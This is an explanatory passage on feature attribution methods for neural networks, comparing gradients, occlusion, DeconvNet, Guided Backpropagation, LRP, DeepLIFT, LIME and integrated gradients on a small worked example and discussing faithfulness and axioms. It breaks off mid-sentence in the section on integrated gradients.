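# Feature attribution: how much of an explanation comes from the model and how much from the method

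## What an attribution claims, and why its errors are hard to trace

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes one input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and scores each feature for its part in producing the output. In a photograph, the features are usually pixels, and the scores form a heatmap, often with red for pixels that raised the output and blue for pixels that lowered it. In a text, each word gets a score. Researchers call the result an attribution map or, in many papers, a saliency map.

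A radiologist may want an attribution map to see whether a tumour classifier responded to the tumour, and a developer may want one to find out why the classifier missed a tumour. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a US bank's proposal to select those reasons with an attribution method. In all these cases, the reader treats the scores as evidence about the model, though they may not be.

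### The model, the input and the map

A model is a function *f* that turns a list of numbers *x* into one or more other numbers. An image classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and then converts the logits into probabilities. An attribution explains one of these outputs, say the logit for "gazelle". The method *E* produces a map, *E*(*f*, *x*), with one score per feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) adds a baseline to the definition, a reference input that stands for "feature absent". For images, the paper uses a black picture. The score of a feature is then its contribution to the prediction relative to that baseline.

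Most of the models discussed here are neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds them up and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples, so the weights hold whatever the network has learned. A very common nonlinear function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Image networks also use convolution, in which a small grid of weights, perhaps 3 × 3, slides across the picture and computes the same weighted sum at every position.

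The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each feature, giving the rate at which the output would change if that feature alone changed slightly. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one pass from the output back to the input, multiplying the local slopes along the way. At a ReLU, the local slope is 1 if the unit was active and 0 if it was not, so the backward signal passes through active units and stops at inactive ones. Engineers use backpropagation mainly to train networks, by finding the slope of the error with respect to each weight. Many attribution methods use the same procedure but continue it back to the input pixels.

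### Two correct answers for one prediction

The model *f* = 2*a* + *b* outputs 12 when *a* = 1 and *b* = 10. Its gradient is (2, 1), because one more unit of *a* adds 2 to the output and one more unit of *b* adds 1. The contributions, weight times value, are (2, 10), which add up to the output. The gradient and the contributions therefore rank the two inputs in opposite orders.

Both maps are right. The gradient measures how much the output would change if an input changed, and the contributions measure how much each input added to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with an investment example. Suppose capital after ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second, and someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The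 gradient shows where the next dollar should go, and it favours the second investment by nearly ten to one. But most of the final $115,000 came from the first investment, which contributed $105,000, while the second contributed $10,000. The paper calls gradient attributions local and contribution attributions global.

Contributions also depend on the starting values chosen for the features, which are easy to overlook. The figures (2, 10) come from measuring both features from zero. If 9 is an ordinary value for *b*, it may be more sensible to measure from *a* = 0 and *b* = 9, which changes the contributions to (2, 1) even though the model and input are the same.

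When features interact, methods can disagree even if they all use a baseline of zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the product *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. Setting either feature to zero makes the output 0, so a method that removes features one at a time gives each a score of 1, and the scores add up to twice the output. Two well-known methods that divide the total among the features give each one half. If the baseline moves to (1, 0), one of those two methods assigns the whole output to *x*₂, since only *x*₂ differs from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey conclude that when two methods make different choices of this sort, their disagreement reflects the choices and not the model.

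That is sound as mathematics, but it helps users only if they know which question a given method answers, and often nobody has specified the question. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) compare explanations to statistics such as the mean. Both reduce a complicated object to a few numbers, which are useful when it is clear what intuitive question they answer. Nearly all attribution methods are meant to find which features are "important", but they give very different results, so Bordt and colleagues argue that they cannot all be formal versions of the same idea.

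For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists, 84% of whom said they encountered conflicting explanations in their day-to-day work. In 86% of responses to a separate online study, practitioners either fell back on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

### When a map looks wrong

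The choice of question doesn't explain every odd map, though. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) show the gradient map of a network that has classified a picture of a gazelle. The bright pixels correspond only roughly to the animal, and many look like random speckle. These scattered pixels may really be central to the network's decision, or the raw gradient may be a poor measure of importance, for instance because the slopes fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person. Smilkov and colleagues favoured the second reading and averaged the maps of many noisy copies of the picture, which gave cleaner results. But one would hope to see a cleaner map on either reading, and with no ground truth to compare against, they had to judge the results by eye.

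The central difficulty with feature attribution is that when a map looks wrong, either the model relies on something odd or the method misrepresents a model that is behaving sensibly, and there is usually no independent way to tell which. Sundararajan and colleagues looked for an empirical test that would separate the two kinds of error and did not find one. They gave this as their reason for turning from experiments to axioms, which are general requirements that a method should meet whatever model it explains.

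One candidate test was to alter the pixels with the highest scores and measure how far the model's output falls. However, the altered picture may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output could fall for that reason alone. Another was to have people draw a box around the object and measure how much of the attribution lands inside it. For a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed also highlighted pixels on the leaf. A box test would count those pixels as the method's mistake, but the network could well have learned that leaves often indicate butterflies.

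The butterfly shows that "ground truth" can mean two things, which *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes. The first is which features determine the correct label, which an expert can often supply. The second is which features influence the model's prediction, whether or not they should. An attribution has to match the second. If a classifier detects pneumonia from a hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray, the correct map highlights the stamp, and a map that highlights the lungs is wrong even if a doctor finds it plausible. The second kind is hard to establish for ordinary data because removing a feature from a photograph means putting something else in its place, and the replacement may itself affect the model.

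### Four things that can shape a map

A pattern on an attribution map can come from the learned weights, the architecture (how the layers are wired, before any training), the input, or the method's own rule. Someone who wants to know what a model has learned is interested in the weights.

The gradient of a linear model equals its weights, so the attribution preserves them exactly. The model's architecture also influences the attribution, but less obviously. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, analyse a minimal convolutional network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over a greyscale image, applies a ReLU and sums the results. Each pixel away from the border is covered by nine positions of the filter. The gradient at that pixel is the sum of the filter weights that touch it from positions where the ReLU is active. Across an evenly lit patch, the nine positions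 are either all active or all inactive, so neighbouring pixels get the same score. At an edge, some are active and others are not, so the score changes. The map therefore traces outlines, and it can do this even when the filter is random and untrained.

The gradient in that calculation is exact, and it correctly describes an untrained network. The only mistake would be to read the outline as something the network had learned.

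Several methods put the input into the map more directly by multiplying the gradient by the pixel values, as the contributions in the linear example did. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a sharp black-and-white edge in the photograph can then appear on the map even if the gradient has no edge there. The multiplication can also hide an object. If black is stored as zero, every black pixel scores zero, so the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball.

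Finally, the method's own rule affects the result. Some methods alter the backward pass, for instance by discarding negative values at every ReLU, so what reaches the pixels is no longer the gradient. Drawing the map also involves decisions. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest, and that the whole map may come out almost black unless one caps the extreme values. One must also decide whether to show the sign of a score or only its size, and they preferred different answers for handwritten digits and for photographs.

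All four can produce much the same picture. Adebayo and colleagues compared several saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that uses no model or training data, and found them strikingly similar. So a crisp outline of a bird on a map for the class "bird" is weak evidence that the network has learned to recognise birds by their shape.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

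*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either without the other. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since it gives the judge no reason for doubt.

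Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgment, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also reject testing faithfulness by whether explanations help people with a task. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and would do better at the task, even though every highlight was meaningless. The argument seems right for ordinary models, but it is weaker when a researcher has built the data or the model so as to know in advance what the model uses.

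*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) applied several methods to a network that classifies breast MRI scans. In malignant cases, most of the methods that explain a particular diagnosis located the lesion, so a clinician might have accepted any of those. Yet when the researchers suppressed the regions each method highlighted, the model's confidence fell much faster for some methods than for others. The paper warns that a map can overlap a lesion because of the image's structure, the preprocessing or the architecture's built-in biases. For language models, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly notes that a fluent and persuasive explanation can still miss the computations that produced the output.

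Faithfulness can also be measured in different ways, and the results can conflict. Suppose a model calls a film review positive if it contains "superb" or "wonderful", and a review contains both. An explanation that highlights only "superb" does perfectly on a test that keeps the highlighted word and deletes the rest, because the model still calls the review positive. It fails completely on a test that deletes only the highlighted word, because "wonderful" is enough to keep the review positive. Both tests are in use, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that they can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They think "accurately reflects the model" leaves choices open that the purpose of the explanation has to settle. Jacovi and Goldberg call for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no judgment, because any explanation shorter than the computation loses something and will be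 inaccurate for some inputs.

A map's appearance cannot show whether it is faithful to the model, so other evidence is needed, starting with axioms and theorems about what a method's rule must do. The rest comes from experiments that scramble the model, plant a known feature in the data, or remove features from ordinary inputs, and from controls on explainers that are themselves trained.

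## How the early methods were designed

Researchers proposed most of the well-known attribution methods between about 2009 and 2017. Critics have since called many of them heuristic, a word that covers three complaints: the designers wrote a rule for assigning credit without first defining a quantity that the scores should equal, they chose the rule's free settings by hand, and they judged the results largely by eye. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a survey, counts the last of these as a major limitation of visualisation methods, since the person inspecting the pictures was typically the method's own author. The complaints fit some methods much better than others, and several designers went well beyond visual inspection.

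A network with two inputs and three hidden units is enough to show how the rules differ:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*a* − *b*), *h*₂ = ReLU(*a* + *b*), *h*₃ = ReLU(*b* − *a*)

*f* = 3*h*₁ − *h*₂ + *h*₃

At *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, the hidden units have the values 2, 4 and 0, so the output is 6 − 4 + 0 = 2. *h*₁ raises the output, *h*₂ lowers it and *h*₃ is inactive. Backpropagation starts at the output and sends a signal of 3 to *h*₁, −1 to *h*₂ and 1 to *h*₃. These are the weights in the formula for *f*. Several of the methods below differ only in which of these three signals they let through.

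### Gradients

Most earlier techniques for finding important features ranked them for a whole dataset. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) wanted to know which features mattered for a single case. They proposed using the gradient of the predicted class probability at that case, which they called an explanation vector.

They tested the idea on a classifier that predicted whether a compound causes mutations in DNA, using counts of 142 molecular substructures. When they averaged the gradients over 4,512 test compounds and ranked the substructures, nine of the ten that chemists know to be toxic came near the top. The other toxic one occurs in very few of the compounds. The five known to have a detoxifying effect came almost at the bottom, with a mean rank of 138. The gradients also reproduced a known exception, which is that epoxides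 usually make a molecule mutagenic but not in steroids. For nearly all the steroids containing an epoxide, the gradient was just below zero.

This is much better evidence than a convincing picture, because the chemistry was already established. But it tests the classifier and the method together, so if the ranking had been wrong, Baehrens and colleagues could not have told from it alone which of the two caused the error.

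They also found that the method gives no explanation for some of the most typical members of a class, because the gradient is zero where the predicted probability peaks. They suggested using second derivatives at such points, but that does not help if the function is flat around them.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied gradients to large image classifiers, reasoning from linear models. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how important the pixel is. Near any given image, a deep network is approximately linear, with the gradient as its weights. The researchers took the absolute value of each gradient component and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three channel values. The linear argument doesn't determine how to combine the channels, so they could also have used a sum or an average.

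Simonyan and colleagues also turned their maps into bounding boxes and entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. That is respectable for a network trained without any information about where the objects were, although a separate colour-segmentation step helped by extending the brightest pixels to the rest of the object. A map can also score well on localisation by highlighting the object even if the network used something else, as with the butterfly on its leaf.

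In the small network, the gradient passes through the two active units and stops at *h*₃. The score of *a* is 3 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 2, and the score of *b* is 3 × (−1) + (−1) × 1 = −4. A map drawn Simonyan and colleagues' way would show the absolute values, 2 and 4.

### Occlusion and DeconvNet

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a classifier recognises the object in a picture or just its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's prediction changed to "tennis ball".

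Each score from this procedure, known as occlusion, is a measured change in the output, so the complaint about an unstated quantity does not apply. But the user still has to choose the size and colour of the square. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the colour affects the scores. A plain square adds edges to the image, and convolutional networks are very sensitive to edges, so some researchers fill the square with random pixels instead.

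One way to occlude an input in the small network is to set it to zero. With *a* = 0, the hidden units become 0, 1 and 1 and the output falls from 2 to 0, so *a* scores 2. With *b* = 0, the hidden units become 3, 3 and 0 and the output rises from 2 to 6, so *b* scores −4.

The same paper introduced DeconvNet (deconvolutional network), which had a different purpose. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to see what pattern in a picture had activated a given unit in the middle of the network, so they ran the network in reverse from that unit down to the pixels. Other researchers later started from the class score instead and used the result as an attribution map.

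The reverse pass has three operations. Many image networks use max pooling, which shrinks a layer by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. DeconvNet records where each of those values came from and puts the signal back in the same place. At a convolution, it applies the same filters, flipped. At a ReLU, it sets negative signals to zero. Zeiler and Fergus argued that because a ReLU never outputs negative values, a valid reconstruction of its output should not contain them either.

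Simonyan and colleagues showed that DeconvNet handles convolution and pooling layers exactly as ordinary backpropagation does and differs only at the ReLU. Backpropagation sets the signal to zero where the unit was inactive in the forward pass, while DeconvNet sets it to zero where the backward signal is negative, whether or not the unit was active.

In the small network, DeconvNet therefore drops the −1 at *h*₂ and keeps the 1 at *h*₃, although *h*₃ contributed nothing. The score of *a* is 3 − 1 = 2, and the score of *b* is −3 + 1 = −2. Neither calculation uses the values of *a* and *b*, so the DeconvNet map is still (2, −2) when the inputs are swapped to *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, even though the output changes from 2 to −2.

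*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) showed the same behaviour in a digit classifier without pooling layers, where the map did not change when the digit was slightly rotated. In a network with pooling, the recorded positions make the map depend on the image. Zeiler and Fergus noted that the reconstruction then resembles a small piece of the original image.

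Zeiler and Fergus judged DeconvNet mostly from examples, but they also checked that a unit's activity fell when a grey square covered the region DeconvNet had picked out for it. The visualisations of a leading network showed gaps and artefacts in its first two layers, and when Zeiler and Fergus made the first-layer filters smaller and spaced them more closely, classification improved. DeconvNet was therefore useful for engineering, but this does not establish what the value at a particular pixel means. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, observed that the method does not aim to give the pixel values a defined meaning, beyond forming a pattern that people can interpret.

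### Guided Backpropagation

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, built a network with no pooling layers. DeconvNet therefore had no pooling positions to record, and it failed to produce recognisable pictures for the higher layers. Their solution, Guided Backpropagation, combines the two ReLU rules, blocking the signal if the unit was inactive or if the signal is negative. They explained that negative signals correspond to neurons that reduce the activation being visualised. They also stated that the result is not a true gradient.

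In the small network, only the signal of 3 at *h*₁ remains, so the scores are (3, −3). The active unit *h*₂ lowers the output by 4 but contributes nothing to the map.

The evidence for Guided Backpropagation was the sharpness of its pictures. Springenberg and colleagues compared it with DeconvNet, but to run DeconvNet on their network they had to insert pooling after training, and they realised that this might have put DeconvNet at a disadvantage. So they repeated the comparison on a network trained with pooling, and Guided Backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures. This was a proper control, but both comparisons tested only image quality.

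Others also judged methods by the sharpness of their images. Grün and colleagues wrote that their side-by-side images very clearly showed the field's progress, with Guided Backpropagation producing the sharpest. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification*, a 2021 review, lists slightly sharper pictures as the benefit of the extra step. Sharpness is evidence about the model only if it comes from what the model has learned, and later proofs cast doubt on whether it does.

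### Layer-wise relevance propagation

In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) started from a requirement they called conservation, which is that every layer must hold the same total "relevance". Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the model's output as the total and passes it back layer by layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

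In the basic rule, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If *z*ᵢⱼ is the value of unit *i* times its weight into unit *j*, then

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the inputs of unit *j*. In the small network, the output of 2 consists of 6 from *h*₁ and −4 from *h*₂, so those are their relevances. The value of *h*₁ is 3 − 1, and its relevance of 6 divides into 9 for *a* and −3 for *b*. The value of *h*₂ is 3 + 1, and its −4 divides into −3 and −1. The totals are (6, −4), which add up to 2 as required.

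The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because the denominator is then close to zero and the scores can grow without limit. Bach and colleagues offered two remedies. One, the epsilon rule, adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator and gives up exact conservation. The other, the alpha-beta rule, treats positive and negative contributions separately:

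*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (α *z*ᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ⁺ + β *z*ᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ⁻) *R*ⱼ, with α + β = 1

The plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative parts. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z-plus rule, under which negative contributions receive no relevance. In the small network, all the relevance of 2 then goes to *h*₁, the only unit with a positive contribution. Within *h*₁, *a* contributes 3 and *b* contributes −1, so *a* receives all the relevance and the scores are (2, 0).

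These scores also add up to 2. The basic rule and the z-plus rule both conserve relevance in this network, but the basic rule gives *b* a score of −4 and the z-plus rule gives it 0. Bach and colleagues knew that conservation doesn't determine the scores, and they presented LRP as a set of constraints with many possible solutions. Montavon and colleagues pointed out that a method conserves relevance even if it spreads the output evenly over all the pixels or assigns all of it to the first pixel.

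The user therefore chose among the solutions. On photographs, Bach and colleagues tried ε = 0.01, ε = 100, and α = 2 with β = −1. They found that a larger ε gave coarser maps with less negative evidence. They described α and β as a way to "control manually the importance of positive and negative evidence", and listed the rules' "heuristic nature" among the open questions.

Montavon and colleagues supplied part of the missing theory with deep Taylor decomposition. They treat each neuron as a separate function and look for a root point, a nearby input at which the neuron's value is zero. Each input's score is the neuron's slope with respect to that input at the root, multiplied by the difference between the input's actual value and its value at the root. If the inputs cannot be negative, as after a ReLU, and one finds the root by shrinking only the inputs that raise the neuron's value, the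 result is exactly the z-plus rule.

For *h*₁, this means shrinking *a* from 3 to 1 while *b* stays at 1. The distance is 2 for *a* and 0 for *b*, so *a* scores 2 and *b* scores 0. If the inputs may take any value, Montavon and colleagues use the nearest root instead, (2, 2). Each input is then 1 away from its value at the root and scores 1. The derivation gives the scores a definite meaning, but the designer still has to choose the root point.

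Montavon and colleagues also required that no score be negative, and they acknowledged that this amounts to assuming the model contains no contradictory evidence. This assumption is false for the small network, where both *h*₂ and *b* lower the output, and scores from the z-plus rule cannot show this.

The group behind LRP also went furthest in replacing judgement by eye with measurement. Bach and colleagues took handwritten digits, inverted the pixels with the highest scores and watched the prediction fall. With enough pixels inverted, a 3 became an 8. Samek and colleagues extended the test to photographs. They replaced 9 × 9 blocks of pixels with random values, starting with the highest-scoring block, until they had altered 15.7% of the image. They then averaged the loss in class score over 5,040 images from each of three datasets. Replacing blocks in the order LRP ranked them caused the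 largest loss on all three, followed by DeconvNet's order and then the gradients'. On one dataset, choosing blocks at random caused a larger loss than using the gradients.

Samek and colleagues used the LRP settings from the earlier paper without tuning them, which makes the result more credible. But the comparison was not quite even. A gradient measures sensitivity to small changes, while the test makes large ones, and they noted that gradients address a slightly different problem. They also left out a simple competitor, the gradient multiplied by the input, which turned out to be almost the same as one version of LRP. Some of LRP's lead may have come from that multiplication.

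### Gradient times input and DeepLIFT

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) reported that multiplying the gradient by the input substantially improves saliency maps, and supported this with example pictures. The paper also interprets the product as an estimate of how much the output would change if the feature were set to zero. In the small network, the scores are 2 × 3 = 6 for *a* and −4 × 1 = −4 for *b*.

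The estimate is right for *b*, since removing *b* changes the output by 4. For *a*, it is three times too large. The gradient at *a* = 3 is valid only down to *a* = 1, where *h*₁ switches off and *h*₃ switches on. As *a* falls from 1 to 0, the output rises from −2 to 0, so removing *a* lowers the output by 2, not 6.

The basic LRP rule also gives the scores (6, −4). Shrikumar and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks, this rule is identical to multiplying the input by the gradient, provided the denominators include each unit's bias, the constant that many networks add to the weighted sum. When relevance passes through two layers, the value of the unit between them appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. This leaves the input times the product of the weights along the path, which is the input times the gradient. LRP in its simplest form is therefore a gradient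 method, although Bach and colleagues had presented it as not using gradients.

Shrikumar and colleagues were not satisfied with gradient times input either, because of saturation. Suppose an output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1 and then stays flat. If both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives both a score of zero. Setting just one of them to zero doesn't change the output, so occlusion also gives both a score of zero, although together they produce the high output.

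Their method, DeepLIFT, compares the network's state on the actual input with its state on a reference input. Backpropagation multiplies the backward signal at each nonlinear unit by the unit's slope. The main version of DeepLIFT instead multiplies it by the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the reference. With a reference of zero, the two saturated inputs each get a score of one half. The scores always add up to the difference between the actual output and the reference output. Integrated gradients and Shapley values, two methods justified by axioms, also have this property. In the small network, DeepLIFT with a reference of zero again gives (6, −4), because no unit has a bias.

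The user has to choose the reference input. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, called this choice critical and said it should be based on knowledge of the subject. For handwritten digits they used all zeros, because the background is zero. For DNA they used either the average frequency of each letter or shuffled copies of the sequence. They pointed out that gradient times input implicitly uses a reference of zero, while plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation use none. They considered this lack of a reference a limitation, because such methods describe the output only at the given input and not over a range of inputs.

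In one test in the 2016 paper, a network had to recognise artificial DNA sequences that contained two patterns, GATA and CAGATG, so explanations could be checked against those patterns rather than judged by eye. DeepLIFT gave high scores to both patterns, but gradient times input missed GATA. Shrikumar and colleagues later found that DeepLIFT's main rule fails on the minimum of two numbers, where it gives all the credit to the smaller one, and they added another rule to fix this. In much of the period's design work, someone similarly found a case where the current rule gave a silly answer and wrote a new rule to fix it.

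### Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and LIME

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, traces the class score back to the last convolutional layer rather than to the pixels. This layer produces a stack of feature maps, each showing where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. An earlier method, class activation mapping, summed these maps using the output layer's weights for the class as coefficients. As Grün and colleagues explain, it needs a network that averages each feature map just before the output. Grad-CAM replaces the output weights with the average gradient of the class score over each feature map, so it works on other convolutional networks too. A final ReLU removes whatever counts against the class.

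Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer because that layer responds to whole objects and still retains their rough position. The resulting map is coarse, often no more than 14 × 14 cells, and has to be enlarged to fit the image. To get finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied it by the Guided Backpropagation map. Shrikumar and colleagues objected that the product still has the problems that Guided Backpropagation causes by discarding negative signals.

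SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the picture. It has two settings, the amount of noise and the number of copies, and Smilkov and colleagues chose both by looking at the maps. They recommended noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. In the small network, a little noise changes nothing, because the gradient is (2, −4) everywhere nearby. Noise strong enough to push *a* below *b* would mix in the gradient from that side, which is (−2, 0). The amount of noise therefore determines how large a region around the input the map describes.

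Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, designed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) to work on any classifier, so it does not use the network's internal structure. LIME deletes random sets of words from a text, or greys out random sets of patches in a photograph, and runs the model on each altered copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the scores.

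Unlike most rules of the time, LIME has an explicit goal, which is to imitate the model as closely as possible in the neighbourhood of the input. But the goal depends on the size of that neighbourhood, which the user or the software has to choose. For tabular data, the software's default width is three quarters of the square root of the number of columns, a figure that does not come from the theory.

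In the small network, the width of the neighbourhood determines which input looks more important. Each input can be present or set to zero, so there are four possible copies. The output is 2 with both inputs, 6 with *a* alone, and 0 in the other two cases. In a very narrow neighbourhood, the copy with both inputs missing carries almost no weight, and the linear model fits the other three exactly, with scores of (2, −4). In a very wide one, all four copies count equally and the scores are (4, −2).

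Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose workings they knew. They trained classifiers that could use only a few words, and LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those words. They also asked people to pick the better of two classifiers from the explanations alone.

### One output, several answers

The table lists the scores for *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, where *f* = 2. Grad-CAM is missing because the small network has no feature maps.

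| Method | Score of *a* | Score of *b* | Sum | The choice behind the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | −4 | −2 | Signals pass through active units only |
| Gradient times input | 6 | −4 | 2 | Each slope is multiplied by the input's value |
| DeconvNet | 2 | −2 | 0 | Positive signals pass, even through inactive units |
| Guided Backpropagation | 3 | −3 | 0 | Only positive signals at active units pass |
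| LRP, z-plus rule | 2 | 0 | 2 | The output is shared among positive contributions only |
| Occlusion to zero | 2 | −4 | −2 | Each input is removed by itself |
| LIME, very narrow | 2 | −4 | −2 | Copies with one input missing dominate the fit |
| LIME, very wide | 4 | −2 | 2 | All copies count equally |

Some of the agreement is accidental. The gradient and occlusion give the same scores at this point, but if *a* rises to 4, the gradient stays at (2, −4) and occlusion gives (4, −4). The gradient and DeconvNet also reach the score of 2 for *a* differently. Both start with 3 from *h*₁, but the gradient subtracts 1 for *h*₂, while DeconvNet ignores *h*₂ and subtracts 1 for the inactive *h*₃.

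The methods disagree most over *b*. Removing *b* raises the output from 2 to 6, so the z-plus score of 0 is hard to defend as a measure of influence. The two occlusion scores add up to −2, but removing both inputs lowers the output by 2, so the sum has the wrong sign. The gradient times input scores do add up to 2, but the score for *a* is 6, even though removing *a* lowers the output by only 2.

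## What axioms fix and what they leave to the designer

The methods in the table gave six different pairs of scores for one output. Axioms can rule out some of those pairs without visual inspection. An axiom must hold for every model and every input, so a violation is a fault in the method, whatever the model has learned. Sundararajan and colleagues began with two axioms, sensitivity and implementation invariance. They concluded that gradients, DeconvNet, Guided Backpropagation, DeepLIFT and LRP each break at least one.

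### Sensitivity and implementation invariance

Sensitivity requires that if an input differs from the baseline in a single feature and the model's output also differs, that feature gets a nonzero score, because no other feature changed. The gradient fails this test. The function *f* = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Moving *x* from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 raises the output by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero. This is the saturation problem that led to DeepLIFT.

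DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation fail for a different reason. In the network ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁) − 1 − ReLU(*x*₂)), a positive *x*₂ can only lower the output, so the backward signal that reaches its ReLU is never positive. Both methods discard negative signals, so *x*₂ scores zero at every input, even though moving *x*₂ from 0 to 1 at *x*₁ = 3 lowers the output from 2 to 1. A companion axiom, usually called dummy, prevents the opposite mistake by requiring a score of zero for any feature that the function does not depend on.

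Implementation invariance says that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs must get equal attributions. The three-unit network shows what happens when a method breaks it. Any number satisfies ReLU(*z*) = *z* + ReLU(−*z*), so −*h*₂ equals −(*a* + *b*) − ReLU(−*a* − *b*), and an engineer could just as well have built the model as

*f* = 3*h*₁ − (*a* + *b*) − ReLU(−*a* − *b*) + *h*₃

The two versions give the same output for every input, and the gradient at (3, 1) is (2, −4) in both. In the original wiring, Guided Backpropagation discards the signal of −1 at *h*₂ and gives (3, −3). In the new wiring, *a* and *b* each connect directly to the output with a weight of −1 and no ReLU, so the signal is kept and the scores become (2, −4). DeconvNet's scores likewise change from (2, −2) to (1, −3). Since both versions compute the same function, only the wiring can explain these changes.

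DeepLIFT gives (6, −4) for both versions of the network, so this example does not show that its attributions can depend on how a function is written. Sundararajan and colleagues found a pair that does. ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁) − 1 − ReLU(*x*₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁ − 1) − ReLU(*x*₂)) are the same function, since the inner expressions differ only when *x*₁ is below 1, where both outputs are zero. At (3, 1) with a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT's main rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second. Ordinary backpropagation does not have this problem because the chain rule gives the same overall slope whatever the intermediate steps. DeepLIFT replaces slopes with ratios of differences, which do not obey the chain rule for functions of several variables.

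Whether LRP gives the two networks conflicting attributions depends on the version of its basic rule. If each unit's bias is left out of the rule's denominators, LRP gives the same two conflicting attributions as DeepLIFT. With the bias included, it equals gradient times input, which is (3, −1) for both networks.

Sundararajan and colleagues also had a practical reason for the axiom. A network often has more weights than it needs to represent its function, so two training runs that start from different random weights can learn the same function with different weights. An attribution that varied between those runs would depend partly on chance.

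### Integrated gradients

The third axiom, completeness, requires the scores to add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), where *x*′ is the baseline. One way to satisfy it is to move from the baseline to the input in many small steps. At each step, each feature receives credit equal to its slope times the distance it moved. These credits add up to approximately the change in the output at that step, so the credits from all the steps account for the whole change between baseline and input.

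Integrated gradients takes this walk in a straight line. Feature *i* then moves at a steady rate of *x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′, which comes outside the sum, and as the steps shrink the total becomes an integral:

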